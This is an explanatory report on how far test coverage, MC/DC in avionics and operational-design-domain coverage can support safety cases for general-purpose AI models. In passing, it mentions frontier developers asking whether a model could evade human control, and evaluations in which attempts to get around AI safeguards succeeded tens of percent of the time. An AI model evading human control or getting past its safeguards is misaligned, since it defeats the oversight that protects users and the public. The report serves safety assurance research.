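# Can test coverage support safety claims about a general-purpose AI model?

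## Safety cases and the form of a coverage argument

Test coverage measures how much of a system, or of the range of situations it might face, a set of tests has reached. Software engineers have long used coverage figures to decide when they can stop testing. In aerospace, rail and nuclear power, engineers also use them as part of the evidence that a system is safe. Coverage doesn't measure safety directly, so this second use requires an argument connecting the two. Engineers know roughly how that argument should go, and where it is weak, for a program with a fixed job. They are much less sure how to make it for a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, because people bring these models all kinds of requests and there is no agreed list of what the tests would have to cover.

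### What a safety case is

Such an argument usually appears in a safety case. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted it after disasters of their own. The regulator sets goals, and the company that builds or runs the system has to show how it meets them. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries have mostly adopted them because they seemed sound. Safety cases can also become a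 paperwork exercise, a danger raised in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Engineers call a reason to doubt any of these a "defeater".

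*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) works through the example of a keypad on a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is a log of user trials with no errors in it. The argument relies on the rule that if nobody made an error, the markings are unambiguous. There are several reasons to doubt this. The log may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials to cover every situation in which a marking could confuse someone, and the users or their working conditions may have been unusual. The paper treats the doubts about the log and the number of trials as settled and leaves the doubts about users and conditions open, so a reader can see what remains uncertain. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test counts only once someone can name the doubt it removes. Goodenough's slides *Using ACs as a Decision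 Aid* (2024) apply this to coverage by using the doubts in the case to determine whether a set of tests is adequate, for instance whether it has to meet MC/DC, a demanding criterion for covering the decisions in a program's code.

The definition mentions a specific use and environment because the same machine can be dangerous in one place and fairly harmless in another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the danger probably falls mainly on maintenance workers, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A test of grip strength that would matter a great deal in the care home's safety case might hardly appear in the factory's.

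### From a percentage to a claim

Coverage is the fraction of items on a list that the tests have reached. If a program has 200 statements and the tests execute 180 of them, statement coverage is 90%. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines a measure of this kind as a function that takes a program, a specification and a set of tests and returns a number between 0 and 1. A team can choose a threshold and stop testing when coverage reaches it. Coverage does not depend on whether the tests pass, so a program could give the wrong answer to every test and still have 100% coverage.

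A coverage argument therefore has to combine the figure with the test results. In its simplest form it runs like this. Engineers divide the possible inputs to a system into regions, or cells. They run at least one test in every cell, and every test passes. They conclude that the system behaves acceptably across its whole domain, and so will behave acceptably in use. The conclusion follows only if four conditions hold:

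1. The list is complete. Every input in the domain belongs to some cell on the list.
2. Behaviour is uniform within each cell. If the system handles one input in the cell acceptably, it handles all the others acceptably too.
3. The oracle is right. An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is acceptable: a specification, a human judge, another program. When it passes an output, the output really is acceptable.
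4. Deployment stays within the list. The inputs that arrive in real use come from the domain that the engineers divided up.

The first and last conditions are easy to confuse. A list can be complete for driving in dry weather, with a cell for every combination of road and traffic, but the car may still encounter snow. Covering 95% of the cells does not make the argument 95% as strong, because the argument gives no reason to trust the system in the untested cells, which may be the ones that were hardest to test.

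In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby uses coverage to support only an intermediate claim, that the system is adequately tested. The evidence for this claim is the test results, together with an account of how engineers chose the tests and how well those tests cover the system. Showing that the system is correct takes further steps, and showing that it is safe takes more still. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers AI in physical systems such as vehicles, similarly treats generating more tests as weak assurance unless it comes with an argument that the tests are adequate.

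### The theory of test selection

This form of argument goes back about fifty years. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors in a program. The definitions are short, and Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, sets them out in symbols. Let D be the set of all inputs, and let OK(d) mean that the program behaves correctly on the input d. A test T is a set of inputs from D, and T succeeds if OK(t) is true for every t in T. A criterion C is a rule that a test must satisfy, such as "execute every statement at least once". Goodenough and Gerhart asked for two properties:

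- C is reliable if all the tests that satisfy it agree. For any T₁ and T₂ that satisfy C, T₁ succeeds if and only if T₂ succeeds.
- C is valid if it is able to expose any error. If OK(d) is false for some d in D, then at least one test that satisfies C fails.

Suppose that C is valid and reliable, and that a test T satisfies C and succeeds. If the program were wrong on some input, some test that satisfies C would fail, because C is valid. Every test that satisfies C would then fail, including T, because C is reliable. But T succeeded, so the program is right on every input.

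Showing that the criterion is reliable and valid requires a proof about the program, which running the tests cannot supply. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which testing every statement, or even every path through the code, was still unreliable. According to Zhu and colleagues, Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid.

Another problem, which Zhu and colleagues credit to Weyuker and Ostrand's *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), is that every criterion is either reliable or valid for any given program. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error, but every test that satisfies the criterion succeeds. Because all those tests agree, the criterion is reliable, even though it can never expose the error. An engineer who repeats the exercise with fresh tests and sees no failures may therefore have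 either a correct program or a criterion that cannot detect its errors.

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed working with smaller regions of the input space, which they called revealing subdomains. In Bougé's account, D is split into parts such that if the program handles any one input in a part correctly, it handles all of them correctly, so one test per part is enough. Bougé calls this assumption a "uniformity hypothesis", and it is the second condition in the list above. He points out that it concerns only the program and its specification. It is true or false before anyone picks a test, so choosing tests more carefully within a part cannot make it true.

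### A fault that survives full coverage

The triangle problem, a standard exercise in software testing, shows how a coverage argument can go wrong. A program reads three whole numbers, A, B and C, as the sides of a triangle and names its type. Suppose a tester lists four cells: equilateral, isosceles (exactly two equal sides), scalene, and not a triangle. The tester tries (3, 3, 3), (5, 5, 3), (3, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 9). The program answers all four correctly, and coverage is four out of four.

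Suppose that the programmer checked for isosceles triangles by asking whether A = B or B = C, and forgot to ask whether A = C. The program will classify (5, 3, 5) as scalene. The list is complete, because any three positive whole numbers fall into one of the four cells. Geometry provides a correct oracle, and we can assume that users enter only positive whole numbers. Only uniformity fails, and only in the isosceles cell. If all three sides range over the same values, A and C are the equal pair in exactly a third of isosceles inputs, and the program misclassifies that third. If the program is written in the most natural way, the four tests also achieve 100% statement coverage.

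The obvious fix is to split the isosceles cell into three, one for each pair of equal sides. This works here, but a tester who thought of it would already half suspect the fault. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) generalize this point in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. After a failure in the field, engineers can always blame the definition of the cell, since some finer division would have separated the good inputs from the bad, but nobody knows beforehand which division that is. If engineers could show that every cell was uniform, they would in effect have proved the program correct, and the tests would add nothing.

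Hamlet and Taylor also checked whether nearly uniform cells would be enough. They extended an earlier simulation that compared tests spread across cells with the same number of tests drawn at random from the whole domain. In every variation they tried, random testing was at least 80% as effective at finding at least one failure. Dividing up the inputs helped mainly when the cells isolated places where failures were likely, and making the cells more uniform helped surprisingly little. Hamlet and Taylor acknowledge that these are simulations with assumed failure rates. They still thought cells essential for debugging and for finding rare catastrophic failures, but they objected to the confidence that people take from tests that find no failures.

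### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on what the tests are supposed to show. Four kinds of claim are common in arguments about AI models, and they need very different evidence.

The easiest claim to support is that a failure exists. One bad output establishes this, provided that the oracle is right. Coverage can help testers decide where to look next, but once they have found a bad output, it doesn't matter whether coverage was 5% or 100%. The input that produced the failure can be strange and unrepresentative.

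The claim that no failure exists is at the other extreme. Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem is a kind of exception, but only if one can prove that the criterion is reliable and valid. A coverage argument for this claim needs all four conditions, and a single input that causes a failure, anywhere in the domain, refutes the claim.

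A safety case may also claim that failures are rarer than some stated rate, such as one in a million uses. This requires tests drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use, and an oracle that can judge a very large number of outputs. It does not require uniform cells. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that about 4.6 million such tests, all successful, give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One successful test in each of 100 cells supports only a rate below about 1 in 25, even if the cells are so well chosen that the tests are as good as random ones. Coverage could be 100% with either set of tests.

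The last kind of claim is that the model lacks a capability. Lee and colleagues give the form "the model cannot perform X harmful capability", and claims like this appear in published safety cases for the most advanced models. Unlike in ordinary testing, the reassuring result is that the model fails the task. A failure may mean that the model cannot do the task, that the tester prompted it badly, or that a more skilled user with more time would have succeeded. McDermid and colleagues note that such a claim draws on red teaming (attempts by experts to make the model misbehave) and on an assessment of how capable the red team was. They doubt that the argument can be strong without a much better understanding of the models.

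### Models without a fixed use

Habli and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for a model that its developers create without explicitly considering the final system in which it will run. With some tuning, the same model might answer questions for a bank's customers or plan a ship's voyage. Such a model is hard to fit into a safety case, which is supposed to be about a particular application in a particular environment.

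McDermid and colleagues describe two traditions of safety work, downstream and upstream, that deal with this differently. In downstream safety, engineers begin with the system in its setting. They identify hazards (situations that could lead to harm), trace their possible causes, and design controls for them. A self-driving car's setting includes the road layout, speed limits and weather, which are part of its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to operate. Developers of the most advanced models have taken the upstream approach. They ask what a model can do, such as whether it could evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon, and they mostly ask this before anyone has settled on a use.

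Engineers in traditional fields sometimes assess a part before they know how it will be used. The automotive standard ISO 26262 allows for a "safety element out of context", which engineers may analyse independently of any particular vehicle. McDermid and colleagues report that this is hard even for an electric motor, and more complex than analysing one actual design, because the analysis has to cover every possible arrangement. A car might have one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Unlike this short list of arrangements, the possible uses of a language model have no obvious end.

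Classical safety cases also rely on predictability, which Lee and colleagues describe as meaning that engineers build to a specification and the same input produces the same output. Developers of general-purpose models train them first and discover much of what they can do afterwards. Companies that build products on these models may not control when the model changes, so their customers may be using a different version from the one they tested. Many tasks also have no settled right answer to compare the output with, so the third condition is in doubt as well as the first and the fourth. Some of these difficulties already affect much narrower AI systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists the size of the problem domain, the oracle problem and the lack of reliable stopping rules among the major limitations of traditional testing for machine learning.

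*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for advanced AI models rely too heavily on testing. These cases tend to argue, at the point of release, that the developer looked for problems and did not find any. In aviation, by contrast, people trust an aircraft because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. The criticism seems fair for a safety case that rests on test results alone, but it leaves open how much tests could contribute to a broader one.

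The acceptable failure rate also depends on the setting. McDermid and colleagues observe that safety engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while in evaluations of AI models, attempts to get around safeguards have succeeded tens of percent of the time. That rate looks far from acceptable, though they add that acceptability depends on the context of use, which is largely missing from the upstream frameworks. They propose a modular safety case, in which one part contains claims about a general-purpose model and its safeguards, and a separate argument covers the hazards of the system that someone builds with it.

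## Code coverage in avionics software

Coverage has its most settled role in aviation. A joint committee of the US and European aviation standards bodies completed DO-178C, a guidance document for aircraft software, in 2011. Regulators accept it as a way for manufacturers to show that their software is fit to fly. Part of it sets out how thoroughly tests must exercise the code, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm. Avionics suits a coverage argument because its programs have fixed jobs and engineers write down in advance what the software should do.

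### What DO-178C requires

Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage required | Total objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision and MC/DC | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | Statement and decision | 69 |
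| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | Statement | 62 |
| D | Minor | None | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 |

Statement coverage requires every statement in the program to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision, meaning a true-or-false expression such as the test in an "if" statement, to come out both ways. A decision may combine several conditions, which are its smallest true-or-false parts. MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage) requires each condition to take both values, and requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

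Take the decision "A and (B or C)". Imagine software that raises the spoilers on an aircraft's wings after landing if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the landing gear is carrying weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). There are eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
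| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A has an independent effect. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. C affects the outcome only when A is true and B is false, so its tests must use those values. If A is false, the spoilers stay down whatever C is, and if A and B are both true, they go up whatever C is.

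The saving grows quickly with longer decisions. Ten independent conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests. MC/DC also catches mistakes that the weaker criteria miss. Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", so the code reads "A and (B and C)". One test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would give full decision coverage, and the faulty code would pass both. MC/DC on the faulty code also requires a test with A and C true and B false, in which the spoilers should go up but don't.

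### What the figure is for

Under DO-178C, engineers derive their tests from the requirements, rather than by looking for inputs that will reach each line of code. They run the tests while a tool records which parts of the code execute, then investigate any code the tests missed. According to a report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the purpose is to measure how complete the requirements-based tests are and to help show that the software has no unintended functions.

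NASA's software engineering handbook lists four explanations for code that the tests did not reach. The code may do something essential that no requirement covers. There may be a requirement but no test for it. The code may be left over and serve no purpose. Or it may be deactivated, which usually means that engineers have kept it for another configuration and don't intend it to run in this one. Each explanation calls for a different response. Engineers can add a missing test, but a missing requirement means that the description of the system was incomplete and may lack other things too.

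Used this way, the coverage figure matters mainly when it falls below 100%, because someone has to explain each gap. A full score is harder to interpret. A tool can list every statement and decision in the program, but that list omits anything the programmer forgot to write.

The faulty triangle program from the previous section never checks whether A = C. The triangles (5, 5, 3), (3, 5, 5) and (3, 4, 5) achieve full MC/DC on its decision "A = B or B = C", which meets the most demanding coverage criterion in DO-178C. The program classifies all three correctly but calls (5, 3, 5) scalene, so these tests miss the fault. A tester working from a requirement that any two equal sides make a triangle isosceles might well find it, which is one reason to derive tests from requirements.

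In a safety case, code coverage supports the claim that the requirements-based tests were thorough and that the program contains little unexplained code. DO-178C does not treat it as proof that the software is correct. Most of the standard's 71 objectives at level A concern other things, such as whether the requirements are accurate, whether the design follows from them, and whether engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. For 30 of the objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. A safety assessment of the whole aircraft determines the level.

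### Studies of coverage and fault detection

Critics in the aviation industry have complained that MC/DC is expensive and finds few important errors. For a long time there was little public data either way, because companies do not like to publish the details of their testing. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) provided some in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*. They tested the attitude control software for HETE-2, a small satellite that MIT was building for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts. The software was about 6,000 lines of C code and kept the satellite pointing in the right direction. A failure could have meant losing the satellite. Dupuy and Leveson followed DO-178B, which, like its successor DO-178C, required MC/DC for level A.

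The testers began with tests based on the specification alone. These found several errors, including a threshold set a thousand times too high. Then they measured coverage and wrote more tests to fill the gaps. Much of the unreached code dealt with faults such as bad sensor readings, which the earlier simulations had never produced. Most of the new tests showed that this code worked, but one crashed the program because a routine for handling an invalid magnetometer reading used an uninitialized pointer.

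Another error involved the satellite's solar paddles. In an early version of the software, a variable was 1 when the paddles were deployed and 0 when they were stowed. The programmers later switched to four bits, one for each paddle, but several places in the code still checked whether the variable was equal to 1, which it never was with all four paddles deployed. The software therefore calculated the satellite's motion as if the paddles were stowed. The difference was so small that nobody had noticed it in the simulations. The testers found the error because they could not make the condition true.

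The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson concluded that it was worthwhile because it revealed important errors that the specification-based tests had missed. Their evidence for measuring coverage in general is stronger than their evidence for MC/DC in particular. Only 11% of the decisions in the program had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. They describe one problem that only MC/DC would have caught, and it would have caused no damage. They also studied only one program and did not check what the same effort would have found if put into other tests.

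That comparison matters because suites with higher coverage usually contain more tests, and more tests find more faults anyway. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tried to separate the effect of coverage from the effect of suite size. They made 31,000 test suites for five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines, by drawing at random from the tests that each program's developers had written. They used mutation testing to measure how well each suite found faults. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, each with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a deleted method call, and counts how many copies fail the tests.

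Across test suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures put the suites in the same order. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was always lower. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size, so coverage was still informative there. The results were similar for statement, decision and condition coverage.

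Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal neglected parts of a program, but that high coverage does not mean the tests are good. They also suggested that the MC/DC requirement in aviation might raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data do not really support the claim about aviation, because none of their randomly drawn test suites came close to the full coverage that aviation requires. These suites were subsets of the developers' complete suites, which themselves achieved only between 9% and 70% modified condition coverage, a close relative of MC/DC. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that some earlier studies found a relationship between coverage and test effectiveness only at very high coverage, and that their own suites may have missed it.

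### From a fault to a visible failure

Why should tests that run all the code miss so many faults? Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, give an explanation based on three things that have to happen before a fault causes a failure. An input has to make the program execute the fault. Executing it has to corrupt the program's state, meaning that some variable takes a wrong value. The wrong value then has to affect the output. The probability that a test exposes the fault is therefore a product:

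P(failure) = P(execution) × P(corruption, given execution) × P(reaching the output, given corruption)

Coverage addresses only the first factor, whether a test executes the faulty code. Suppose that a program should check whether an altitude is above 1,000 feet, but the programmer wrote "at or above". Every test that reaches the line executes the fault, but the check gives the wrong result only when the altitude is exactly 1,000 feet. If that happens in one run in a thousand, and the error affects the program's output in one in ten of those runs, the program fails in one run in 10,000. A hundred random tests would execute the line a hundred times but have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

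In *PIE*, Voas (1992) turned the model into a way to estimate all three probabilities for each part of a program. As Voas and Miller describe the procedure, a tool first counts how often random inputs reach a given line. It then makes small changes to the line and records how often they alter the program's state. Finally, it overwrites a variable with a random value while the program is running and checks whether the output changes. If the output changes in three attempts out of ten, the estimate for the third probability is 0.3. A long run of successful tests is good evidence that there is no fault at that point if all three estimates are high, but the tests could easily have missed a fault if the estimates are low.

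A program with no branches or loops is the easiest kind to cover, because a single test runs every line. Voas and Miller point out that, under the model, testing may still be less likely to reveal faults in such a program than in one with a complicated structure.

In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in realistic safety-critical software. They studied four avionics systems from the manufacturer Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They made 250 versions of each system, each with one fault. They then used a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible behaviours, to generate tests with the highest MC/DC that the system allowed. For comparison, they generated random tests of the same total length. They judged the results first by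 checking only the system's outputs, then by checking all its internal variables as well. The table gives the median percentage of faults found.

| System | MC/DC tests, outputs only | Random tests, outputs only | MC/DC tests, internal variables too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 100.0 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 88.6 |
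| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 96.3 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 72.3 |
| Infusion pump, management | 31.6 | 11.3 | 69.6 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 78.9 |

On all four avionics systems, random tests found more faults than tests built to achieve MC/DC. The MC/DC tests found more on the other three systems, where random inputs left much of the code unreached, but they still found fewer than half of the faults when only the outputs were checked.

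The right-hand column shows where the faults were hiding. In the first cockpit display system, the MC/DC tests produced a wrong internal value for 88.6% of the faults, but a wrong output for only 18.6%. Most of the faults met the first two of Voas's conditions and then disappeared before they reached the output. (For the docking and pump systems, Gay and colleagues could not remove the seeded faults that never affect the output at all, so the right-hand figures there may be somewhat inflated.)

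In the spoiler example, a programmer could write the same logic in two steps, first setting D to "B or C" and then testing "A and D". Three tests would then achieve full MC/DC: one with A and B true and C false, one with only C true, and one with only A true. The second test shows that C can change D, but the spoilers stay down because A is false. If C should never have been in the program, all three tests would still pass. The single-line version requires a test with A and C true and B false, which would catch the mistake. 100% MC/DC is therefore weaker evidence for the two-step version, even though both versions behave identically.

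A stricter criterion called Observable MC/DC addresses this by requiring a path from each condition to something the tester can see. In the first cockpit display system, tests that satisfied it found 90.5% of the faults from the outputs alone. Much of the improvement came from having more tests, since random tests of the same length found 83.5%.

Gay and colleagues also used coverage to check tests generated by other means, which is closer to its role in DO-178C. They generated random tests and kept a subset that preserved the MC/DC of the whole collection. On the vertical flight guidance system, these subsets found 81.9% of the faults, compared with 76.6% for purely random suites of the same length. The two performed almost equally on the first cockpit display system. None of the study's tests came from requirements, so the results do not measure how well the full aviation process works.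 They are better evidence against relying on a tool that generates tests to meet a coverage target.

### Why the method loses its force on neural networks

All of these results concern programs in which the code determines the behaviour. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Each unit, or neuron, in a typical network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The code for this is short and consists mostly of loops that repeat the same arithmetic, and nearly all of it runs on every input.

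Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, conclude that the usual coverage measures can no longer be used to distinguish good testing from bad. They note that every neuron is computed for every input, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Counting decisions doesn't help much, because if the code uses an "if" statement to replace negative values with zero, one input to a network with thousands of neurons will almost certainly trigger both outcomes.

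Suppose someone trained a network to classify triangles. Its code would not compare the sides, so if it misclassified (5, 3, 5), the cause would be somewhere in the weights rather than in a comparison of sides A and C that a programmer left out. If an engineer replaced all the weights with random numbers, the network could no longer classify triangles, but the same test would produce the same coverage figure. In Voas's terms, every run meets the first condition, and the coverage figure contains no information about the other two.

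The procedure for investigating gaps also fails for neural networks. In conventional avionics software, an engineer who finds an unreached line can ask which requirement it serves. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that humans cannot interpret the weights of a deep network, which limits how well the weights can be traced to requirements. Much of the intended behaviour was never written down as requirements, because it came from the training data. If some part of a network stayed inactive throughout testing, nobody could say with confidence whether a test was missing, a requirement was missing or that part served no purpose. *ML meets aerospace*, by Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, likewise lists the limits of inspecting a model's internals among the reasons current aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning.

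A large language model also runs the same code for each small piece of text it processes, so it executes almost the same statements for a greeting as for a request for help building a weapon. Some language models send each piece of text through only part of the network, but the code is the same whichever part they use. A coverage figure for that code therefore supports almost no claim about how the model will respond to a new request.

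Code coverage can still help to show that the conventional software around a network works as intended, such as the routines that load the weights, check the inputs or shut the system down. Regulators and industry are writing separate aviation guidance for machine learning, which focuses much more on the data. The draft standard that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe keeps DO-178C for the software that implements the network, but that software can be free of faults and still run a badly trained model. Researchers have also proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code, in some cases with criteria modelled on MC/DC.

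## Operational design domains in road and aviation practice

Because code coverage reveals little about a neural network, engineers can instead measure how well the tests and data cover its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, such as the weather, the road or the altitude. The ODD concept comes from automated driving, and aviation regulators have since adopted it for machine learning.

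### Automated driving

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE International defines six levels of driving automation. SAE published the standard in 2014 and added the ODD in a 2016 revision. A driving system's ODD includes any limits on weather, location, time of day, traffic and type of road. The ODD also separates the top two levels, since a level 4 system drives without human help inside its ODD, as a robotaxi does in one city, while a level 5 system would have no such limits and could go anywhere a competent human driver could.

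J3016 does not provide a detailed format for writing an ODD. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, offers a common set of attributes grouped into scenery, environmental conditions, and dynamic elements, which include other road users and the vehicle's own speed. The following ODD, for an imaginary driverless shuttle in a business park, is much shorter than a real one would be.

| Group | Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
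|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Mapped roads within the park | All other roads |
| Scenery | Junctions | T-junctions and crossroads | Roundabouts, railway crossings |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 2.5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, any snow |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 200 m | Less than 200 m |
| Environment | Light | Daylight | Dusk and night |
| Dynamic | Road users | Cars, vans, cyclists, pedestrians | Trams, horses |
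| Dynamic | Shuttle's speed | Up to 25 km/h | Above 25 km/h |

In a safety case, this table limits the claim. The developer has to show that the shuttle is acceptably safe on these roads in daylight and light rain, and can leave snow out of the argument. Engineers also use the table to decide what data to collect and which tests to run. If all the training images come from dry days, checking them against the row for rain reveals the gap. Engineers can measure coverage by counting how many of the permitted combinations the tests have reached.

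The limits are only useful if the shuttle stays within them, so it also has to detect when it is about to leave them. J3016 requires a level 3 system to ask a human to take over, early enough for them to respond. A level 4 system has to handle the situation itself, for instance by pulling over. The shuttle can predict dusk and measure rain with a sensor, but it may get little warning of a fog bank.

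Some exclusions are also easier to enforce than others. The operator can keep the shuttle off roads outside the park but can't stop a horse from wandering in. Leaving horses out of the ODD shortens the list but doesn't make an encounter less likely. Narrowing an ODD can therefore move a hazard from testing to monitoring, and the safety case must still cover it.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what such a safety case should address. The developer has to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe, and independent assessors check the case. The standard doesn't specify a number of test miles or a pass mark. It lists many topics and known pitfalls, and developers must consider each one or explain why it doesn't apply. For the ODD, the argument has to cover how the developer defined the domain, whether the definition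 omits anything relevant, and what happens when the vehicle leaves the domain.

UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking the safety case once vehicles are on the road. They choose measurements, called safety performance indicators, that would show a claim in it to be false. If the safety case assumes that horses enter the park less than once a year, the developer would have to revise it after three entered in a month. A list of operating conditions drawn up before deployment is bound to have gaps, and these measurements can help the developer find some of them.

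### Completeness and representativeness in aviation

The committee writing a machine learning standard for aviation drew on UL 4600, among other sources, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. But aviation describes its domains somewhat differently. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Pai, Escorihuela and colleagues (2023) contrast the scenario-based ODDs that developers of self-driving cars use with their own "data-centric" approach, which starts from the parameters that define the domain and the kinds of data the application may receive.

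The most detailed requirements for covering an operational design domain are in a March 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The paper is non-binding guidance. It sets objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them, and lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways a manufacturer might meet each objective. Three of the objectives concern coverage.

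The first, DM-07, requires the manufacturer to verify its data throughout the project. To check that a dataset is complete, engineers compare it with the requirements and the ODD. One method is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the input space into boxes, and count the data points in each box. EASA acknowledges that completeness is hard to assess because engineers often lack reliable information about how conditions vary in operation. They have to work case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement.

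DM-07 also requires the data to be representative, which means that engineers sampled it independently and according to the right distribution. For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, they can use standard statistical tests to compare the dataset's distribution with the expected one. They should set the requirements for these methods beforehand, so that they don't choose a test because their data passes it. Representativeness is harder to check for images because, as EASA observes, it is "impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". A dataset can therefore match the expected mix of altitudes and times of day and still be unrepresentative in ways that nobody has measured.

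Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, 5% of landings take place at night and 2% in heavy rain, and the two are independent. A representative set of 10,000 landings would contain about ten in heavy rain at night. Even if the system handled all ten correctly, its failure rate in those conditions could be as high as one in four, at 95% confidence. The engineers could fill the gap by adding a thousand landings in those conditions, but the average score on the enlarged set would no longer estimate how often the system fails in service unless they gave the extra landings less weight.

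The second objective, DM-08, requires the manufacturer to review the data again and reassess the ODD once the finished model has passed its tests on the target hardware. The manufacturer must confirm that the test data covers the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but the objective does not specify what level is necessary.

The third, LM-16, requires the manufacturer to confirm that it has finished verifying the trained model. The evidence includes a performance evaluation covering all pairs of ODD parameters. Covering pairs is a compromise, because a test set can include rain at night, rain on a short runway and a short runway at night without including rain on a short runway at night. The result also depends on how finely the manufacturer divides each parameter, and LM-16 gives no rule for this. Manufacturers must also check that the model is stable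 across the whole ODD, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise don't have unacceptable effects on its output.

DM-08 and LM-16 serve a similar role to code coverage in DO-178C. EASA calls this stage "verification of verification" and says it supports confidence that the model has no unintended behaviour. Unlike with code coverage, people have to write the list of operating conditions themselves, and no tool can detect a missing one. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which applies these objectives, has engineers check representativeness before completeness, on the grounds that coverage provides meaningful assurance only if the dataset adequately represents the intended ODD.

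EASA doesn't rely on coverage alone. Objective LM-04 asks for a "generalisation bound", a mathematical limit on how much worse the model might perform in operation than on its training data. One formula in the concept paper sets this limit at

√[(d × log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the limit doesn't hold, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns the type of model can fit. With a million examples, a VC dimension of 10,000 and δ at 1%, the limit is about 0.23, so a model with a 1% error rate in training could have a 24% error rate in service. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 10,000, and EASA concludes that for such models these limits are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. Manufacturers can use a large, separate test set to get limits that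 don't depend on the model's complexity.

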